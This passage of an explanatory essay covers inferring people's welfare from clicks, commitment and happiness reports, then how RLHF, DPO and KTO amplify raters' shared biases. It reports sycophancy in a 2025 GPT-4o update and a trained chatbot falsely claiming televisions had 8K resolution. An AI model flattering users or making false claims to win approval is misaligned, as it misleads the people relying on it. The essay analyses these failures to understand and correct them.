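This result differs from that of the Facebook audit, where the feed favoured people's own group but their considered ratings did not. On Twitter, people's considered ratings also favoured their own side, so a platform that ranked posts by those ratings alone might show people a more one-sided feed. The evidence is limited because each alternative feed drew on only about twenty posts, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. Users might welcome polite posts from opponents if they saw any. When Milli and colleagues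 broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. However, the researchers added that preference themselves, without asking users whether they shared it.

### Slower behaviour and small surveys

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they also record other actions that take more thought. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end or commenting. If people click on a certain kind of article but rarely finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want.

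Giving more weight to slower actions should reduce bias without removing it. Suppose psychologists score each action from 0 (fully deliberate) to 1 (fully automatic). A ranking trained on clicks, which score 0.8, places posts by the user's own group 3 slots too high, and one trained on comments, which score 0.5, places them 2 slots too high. A straight line through these points predicts a bias of 0.3 slots for fully deliberate behaviour, while a curve on which bias falls by the same proportion for each equal drop in the score predicts 1.0. The platform has no record of such behaviour, so it can't tell from its data which prediction is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that the platform needs a psychological theory of how the bias changes.

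It is also unclear whether slower behaviour should always be trusted over faster behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have practised a lot in a predictable setting. Someone can also put a lot of thought into a furious reply to a post they wish they had never seen.

They also propose surveying a small group of users carefully, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying that relationship to everyone. For example, the maker of the smart pantry might learn from a survey that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes regret it much less. It could then treat the same purchases differently for the two groups, including customers it never surveyed.

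Here is how this might work on a social media platform that asks 2,000 users about posts they clicked on:

| Kind of post | Chance that a user clicks | Share of clickers who wanted to see it | Chance of a click that the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 12% | 25% | 3% |
| Hobby | 8% | 75% | 6% |

Hobby posts replace quarrels at the top when the platform ranks by the last column instead of by clicks. The platform can calculate that column for millions of users because it knows how likely each of them is to click and takes the middle figure from the survey.

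The method assumes that the relationship found in the survey stays the same, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge. The new ranking may change that relationship. Once hobby posts rank higher, people who want attention have a reason to disguise quarrels as hobby posts, and the 75% will fall, so the platform would have to keep repeating the survey. The survey also can't cover kinds of content that didn't exist when people answered it, and it can mislead if respondents differ from other users in ways the platform doesn't record.

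If people overstate how much they like hobby posts because it makes them look well-rounded, the platform will apply that error to everyone, and a larger survey will not correct it. The survey answers play the same role as the considered choice D\* in Ludwig and colleagues' notation, and the platform has to assume that they are suited to that role.

### Paying to be stopped

People give up little when they state a preference or order an apple for next week. A person who gives up money or freedom to limit their own later options, which economists call commitment, provides stronger evidence.

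Someone's willingness to pay to restrict their later options can rule out some innocent explanations of a changed choice. The person who orders fruit in advance in case they have an upset stomach switches to the snack on the three days in four when it is better for them by 1 unit. They would lose 0.75 units a day on average if the snack were locked away, so they would never pay for a lock. If someone does pay for one, waiting to see how they feel can't be the whole explanation for their changed choice.

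The best evidence on digital habits comes from *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Randomly chosen participants could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it.

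Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them until the experiment ended. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

A separate treatment, also assigned at random, paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. So using these apps is partly a habit, in which use today increases use later. When Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model, they estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less (31%) without self-control problems.

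The figure depends on what counts as a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues define it as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, so the earlier choice is the right one by definition in their model. Someone who trusted the later choice could accept all of their data and conclude that people plan to use their phones less than they will later want to. People kept their limits for weeks after experiencing them, which counts against this view. However, every change to a limit took effect the next day, so these decisions were also made in advance.

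Individuals also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A phone that cut everyone's use by 48 minutes would cut at least 38 minutes too much for the first group and leave the second group with more than half of their overuse. Letting people set their own limits avoids this. However, the brief notes that the surveys had guided participants to set limits in line with their stated ideal, and that the limit-setting feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

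Other studies give reasons to be wary of commitment as evidence. In an experiment reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that committed them to going to the gym more often. About half of those who signed also signed contracts to go *less* often, which makes little sense as a remedy for weak willpower. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced the demand for contracts. Some people may sign because they are confused or want to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept and adjusted their limits for 12 weeks, whereas the gym contracts were unfamiliar one-off offers. They add that people who used the limits more also showed other signs of wanting to cut down.

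People can also choose a commitment that harms them. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income clients of a bank chose their own savings plans and the penalties for breaking them. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. A person's request for a commitment is therefore not enough to show that the commitment will help them.

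If the person pays for a lock on the snack, that is still useful evidence for the kitchen assistant. If eating the snack is a lapse, the lock prevents it. If the person merely finds the snack tiring to resist, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, the lock saves them the effort. The assistant should keep the snack away in both cases, so it does not need to know which is true. But at four o'clock the same person may offer more to open the lock than they paid to close it.

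### Reports of happiness

People's reports of how they feel can disagree with the limits they set for themselves, as the phone experiment shows. Being paid to cut down raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. Having access to the limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect of either treatment on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, though they measured the effects of only a few weeks of reduced use. Judging by the limits people set, they use their phones much more than they want to, but their reported happiness gives little evidence that the excess does them much harm.

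People don't always try to choose what will make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people and asked which option they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. One decision was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows 6.

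What people said they would choose matched what they expected to make them happier 83% of the time on average, but the rate varied a lot between decisions. Among students at Cornell University, it was about 95% for a choice between an apple and an orange, and 62% for a choice between following a passion and pursuing a practical career. In a sample from a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher salary, and only 1% said the reverse. If the disagreements were just random error, these two figures would be similar. In all seven decisions that involved money, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being.

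People may lean this way because they overrate what a salary will do for them, or because they care about things other than their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues controlled for predicted well-being and found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped to explain choices. Someone who takes the tiring job to pay for a child's education, for example, is not making a mistake.

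These were hypothetical choices, but a study of real ones gave a similar result. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The trade-offs implied by the rankings differed substantially from those implied by the students' expected well-being. Answers about life satisfaction were closer to the students' choices than answers about happiness, so a developer who uses such reports also has to decide which question to ask.

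Bernheim gives several reasons for keeping choice as the primary evidence of welfare. When people choose, they weigh up different aspects of their lives, which an adviser also needs to do on their behalf. Their answers to a survey depend on what its words mean to them. For example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, but she takes a soda because she has to drive home. Her idea of "happy" leaves out something that matters to her welfare.

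Bernheim also doubts that people use a happiness scale in the same way at different times. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, but many would pay large sums to reverse it. They may have changed their idea of what a middling score means. In a pilot survey that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, many people rated their past happiness below 4 out of 7, but very few rated their current happiness that low, perhaps because people don't like to admit that they are sad now.

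Bernheim still finds these reports useful for predicting informed choices. For example, people deciding where to live may misjudge how they will feel about a long commute, and reports from commuters could help correct this. Answers to several questions together can predict choices better than answers to any one of them, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which question measures true well-being.

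This works well when the problem is a lack of information, but it helps less with the snack. Bernheim's first argument assumes that people weigh their options when they choose, which may not be true of someone reaching into a cupboard at four o'clock. And a developer who uses happiness reports to predict the person's informed choice must still specify whether that choice is made a week ahead or on the day.

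### Another equation and another unknown

The earlier equations for the snack and the fruit show why more evidence does not settle the matter by itself. As before, v is the considered value of the snack minus that of the fruit, b is the pull of having the snack within reach, and a is the pull of a good resolution. Suppose the developer adds a survey on Sunday evenings, and the answers imply a difference of −0.80 on the same scale. The survey may have a lean of its own, c, if people like to give answers that make them look sensible:

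- On the spot: v + b = 1.10
- Week ahead: v − a = −1.39
- Survey: v + c = −0.80

There are now three equations and four unknowns, and a happiness report would add one more of each. If the developer trusts the survey and sets c to zero, v is −0.80 and the assistant serves the fruit. If the developer trusts the on-the-spot choice and sets b to zero, v is 1.10, the survey understates the person's liking for the snack by 1.90, and the assistant serves the snack.

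The developer can measure some of these leans. If anonymous answers implied a difference of −0.50 instead of −0.80, then 0.30 of the survey's lean would probably come from the person's wish to look good to whoever reads the answers. But the anonymous answers might still reflect what the person would like to want. To rule that out, the developer would have to decide that an answer given at some other time has more authority.

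## How training on human ratings treats the raters' mistakes

Chatbot developers also have to decide when to trust a person's judgment of an answer, and they usually choose the most convenient time. Raters and users judge an answer as soon as they read it, before checking its claims or acting on its advice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward from these judgments using a very simple model of how people choose.

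### The choice model inside RLHF

Rawat describes the standard procedure in three stages:

1. Developers train a model to imitate example answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward to the comparisons.
3. Developers train the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the stage 1 model.

Stage 2 uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

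P(rater prefers A to B) = logistic(R(A) − R(B)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This is logit choice with two options. If the answers have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the better answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

Like logit choice models in general, the formula treats every error as random noise and has no term for systematic bias. It therefore predicts that, for any pair of answers, raters will choose the better one more than half the time.

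Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a wrong one that flatters the user, and 60% prefer the flattering one. The learned reward gap is ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 in favour of the flattering answer. The accurate answer might really be better by 1, with flattery shifting raters' preferences by 1.41 in the other direction. The comparisons measure only the net gap, so adding more raters would not separate the two effects.

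Stage 3 then acts on this number. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the stage 1 model gives answer y, and let λ be the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the learned reward is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/λ)

In the example, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 to the power 1/λ:

| Penalty λ | Flattery after training, if the model began at 50% | Flattery after training, if it began at 10% |
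|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Weakening the penalty, like lowering the temperature of a copying system, removes raters' random errors and strengthens any error that most of them share. If only 40% of raters had preferred the flattering answer, the training in the last row would have reduced how often the system gives that answer from 50% to 2%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to get

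R(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels in any comparison of two answers. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a prediction of each comparison from the model's own probabilities, and developers adjust those probabilities until the predictions fit the raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer flattery, the gap must again be 0.41, and the odds of flattery again rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1/λ. DPO is easier to run than the three-stage procedure, but it makes the same assumption about raters.

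### Raters and flattery

Raters tend to prefer flattering answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined a large set of human comparisons and found that whether an answer matched the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred. Both people and reward models also sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a correct one. The assistants they tested are long out of date, but the finding about human raters doesn't depend on them.

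OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

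Before the release, OpenAI had a small group of users try the new model. They liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision. The user test measured much the same immediate approval that the new reward had encouraged, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

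### Ratings before and after people learn the facts

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of the gap between immediate and better-informed ratings. In its experiment, 200 online participants shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They couldn't see the relevant features and had to ask a chatbot. Some used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and others used one trained on ratings given after the rater saw how the purchase turned out. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

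| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and the cheapest suitable product scores 1. On average, participants who used the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, yet their initial ratings were about as high as the other group's. In one example, this kind of training led a model to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

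An AI judge supplied the training ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly human ratings would have pushed the chatbot towards false claims. It does show that human shoppers failed to notice such claims when they gave their first ratings. The researchers had also assigned the requirement, so the later rating was clearly the better guide.

There is less evidence from everyday use. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation and to rate it again when they seem to have acted on it, for instance when a booking confirmation arrives. Over two weeks, eight participants re-rated 71 conversations. When they revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. With so few participants, this result is only suggestive, and being asked again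 may have caused some of the revisions.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real chats that could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs. Users gave these chats a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than they gave chats in general, but the paper has no later ratings. Some of those users may have been right to be pleased, since the chats were classified by potential harm rather than actual harm.

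### Showing raters what happened next

Liang and colleagues propose their training method as a remedy. After each answer, a second model simulates what the user would do and what would happen as a result, and the rater sees this simulation before rating the answer. Raising false hopes then doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, because its promises don't affect the simulated outcome.

The method assumes that the simulation is roughly right and that judgments made after seeing the outcome are more reliable than those made before. The second assumption can fail when the outcome depends partly on luck. Sensible investment advice can lose money, and a rater who sees the loss may mark the advice down, even though it was not a mistake by Ludwig and colleagues' definition. Simulating many outcomes for each piece of advice and averaging the ratings would reduce this problem.

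Developers can also replace human raters with an AI model that judges answers against written principles or its own standard of quality. Rawat points out that the resulting preferences no longer come from a sample of people. The AI judge's errors then replace the raters' errors, and the judge's errors may also be skewed in one direction.

### Raters who disagree for hidden reasons

Pooling raters can also favour flattery, even if most raters see through it. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer, a smooth flattering one and a clumsy flattering one. Of the raters, 60% rank them in that order. The other 40% enjoy flattery and rank the smooth answer first, the clumsy one second and the accurate one last.

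| Answer | Share of votes against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% against smooth, 60% against clumsy | 1.2 |
| Smooth flattery | 40% against accurate, 100% against clumsy | 1.4 |
| Clumsy flattery | 40% against accurate, 0% against smooth | 0.4 |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by these totals. It gives smooth flattery a reward about 0.30 higher than the accurate answer's, although 60% of raters prefer the accurate answer. Smooth flattery gets the higher reward because it beats the clumsy answer every time.

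Ranking by such totals is a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that ordinary preference learning implicitly follows this rule when the comparisons depend on something hidden from the developer, such as who is rating or what they were told to look for. To address this, they propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. The developer can then train the model cautiously, for example by rewarding answers whose low-end score is good.

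They tested this on data that mixed two sets of ratings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Using the score ranges cautiously made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. This remedy assumes that raters' mistakes show up as disagreement. If nearly all raters are swayed by the same flattery, the range will be narrow and the developer will get no warning. When raters do disagree, the range doesn't show which of them are mistaken.

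Rawat gives a more extreme example of how pooling can fail, based on a theorem that Ge and colleagues published in 2024. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features, the Bradley-Terry fit can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. This can happen when two answers are nearly identical, since the weights that best fit larger differences elsewhere may put that pair in the wrong order. In Rawat's simulation, the error became more common as the data grew, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it appeared in all 30 runs.

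### Loss aversion as part of the objective

Other researchers have replaced the Bradley-Terry model with one that draws on psychology. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues start from the part of prospect theory in which people are loss-averse and judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not comparisons. It measures the reward r of an answer by how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began, as DPO does, and maximises the average of

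- w₁ · logistic(β(r − z)) for answers labelled good
- w₂ · logistic(β(z − r)) for answers labelled bad

Here z is the reference point, which reflects how far the model has drifted overall, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Because the value levels off, labels that strongly contradict the model have little effect on training, which helps if those labels are mistakes. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat methods that learn from comparisons.

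Loss aversion occurs if w₂ is larger than w₁. As a rough example, suppose a bold style of answering gets 80 good labels and 20 bad ones, while a cautious style gets 55 good and 5 bad, with 40 answers left unlabelled. The bold style scores higher, 60 to 50, if both kinds of label count equally, but the cautious style scores higher, 45 to 40, if bad labels count double.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why people react so strongly to bad answers. A wrong dose or a broken program can harm a user far more than a good answer helps, and then the extra weight reflects their welfare. But if users overreact to small annoyances, the extra weight builds their mistake into the system. Kőszegi and Rabin would use a model of a bias to work out what people want without it, whereas KTO maximises the value that people are assumed to perceive, including the bias. In practice, developers usually set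 the weights equal or use them to compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. KTO's good results are therefore weak evidence about whether loss aversion is a preference or a mistake.

### Predicting first and applying preferences later

All these methods put preferences into training. Economists have studied an alternative in which a system first learns to predict the facts, and someone then applies preferences to its predictions.

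*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers commonly give pneumonia cases 99 times the weight in training. The alternative is to train without weights and adjust the predicted probabilities afterwards. The second method did better even by the weighted measure the first method trains on, with an average loss 6.96% lower over five runs. It also had the lower average loss in all six other tests. The final diagnoses improved less, and for two of the conditions they were no better.

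Autor and colleagues explain this by separating learning to tell cases apart from choosing what to report, both of which training rewards. If two patients' true chances of pneumonia are 10% and 50%, the best reports under the 99-to-1 weights are 92% and 99%. These are so close that the system has little incentive to learn the difference between the patients. A system trained without the weights has to learn it, and a doctor can then apply the 99-to-1 ratio by acting whenever the reported chance is above 1%.

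In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves a general version for predictions with two possible outcomes. If putting preferences into training reduces the reward for learning more, then predicting first is at least as good for every later decision, whatever the decision-maker's goals. This condition can fail under some common ways of scaling the weights, so developers need to check that it holds. The result also assumes that users can turn a probability into the right decision without effort.

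People often can't make good use of an AI's predictions. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments. When using a prediction takes effort, putting preferences into training can be better because the output is simpler. Suppose decisions based on the full prediction are worth 10 and those based on the simpler one are worth 9, while the full prediction takes 0.5 units of attention to use and the simpler one takes 0.3. The simpler one is better if a unit of attention is worth more than 1/0.2 = 5, provided the user would still consult both. Gans adds that a simple display, such as a few risk categories, may save the same effort without reducing what the system learns.

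Gans treats RLHF as a case of putting preferences into training. It improves results if the reward is right and the goal is stable. If different users want different things, a model trained hard on one mixture of goals becomes less useful for the others. If the reward is wrong, harder training can magnify the error. Gans writes such a reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true quality of an answer and s is something that raters reward by mistake. Suppose the accurate answer has q = 0.8 and s = 0.2, and the flattering one has q = 0.3 and s = 0.9. With α at 0.6 the accurate answer scores 0.56 and the flattering one 0.54. With α at 0.5, the scores are 0.50 and 0.60, and a model trained with a weak enough penalty will almost always flatter.

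For a chatbot, predicting first could mean training one system to estimate whether an answer is true and another to estimate whether the user will like its tone. The developer would then generate several answers, choose among them using both estimates, and be able to change the weight on tone without retraining. But Autor and colleagues had diagnostic labels to learn from. A developer who has only ratings can predict only ratings, so this approach works best for the parts of an answer that someone can check.

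### Why a learned reward is not a measure of welfare

Rawat warns that optimising for preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation. In economics, a structural model is a choice model whose parts keep their meaning when circumstances change. The 0.41 in the flattery example has no such interpretation. It reflects the odds that particular raters picked one answer over another under particular conditions. It might change sign if the raters had ten more minutes to check the facts, even though neither answer would be any more useful.

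Judging welfare also requires comparisons that ratings leave out. The constant that cancels in DPO differs from question to question, so the data show which of two answers to a question raters prefer, but not whether either is better than no answer. A chatbot could give the preferred reply every time and still leave people worse off than if they hadn't used it. The reward also gives little information about kinds of answer that raters never saw, and it depends on who the raters were.

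Researchers often don't draw these distinctions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

A structural model helps only if it includes what the person cares about. Rawat simulated a worker who cared about pay and working conditions and could only say which of two career paths was better. A model with the right structure needed 25 comparisons to find a job-search strategy worth 99.9% of the best possible. A model that ignored differences in working conditions stayed at about 91%, even with 5,000 comparisons.

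A structural model of the flattery example would need a term for the pull of flattery and some evidence of its size. A developer could pay a second group of raters to check the facts before choosing. If 73% of them preferred the accurate answer, that answer would be better by about 1, so the pull on the first group would be about 1.41. The developer could then subtract that pull from other comparisons where it is likely to be similar. This assumes that raters who know the facts judge better, which few people would dispute. The correction would not help with a user who knows that an answer is flattering and wants it anyway.
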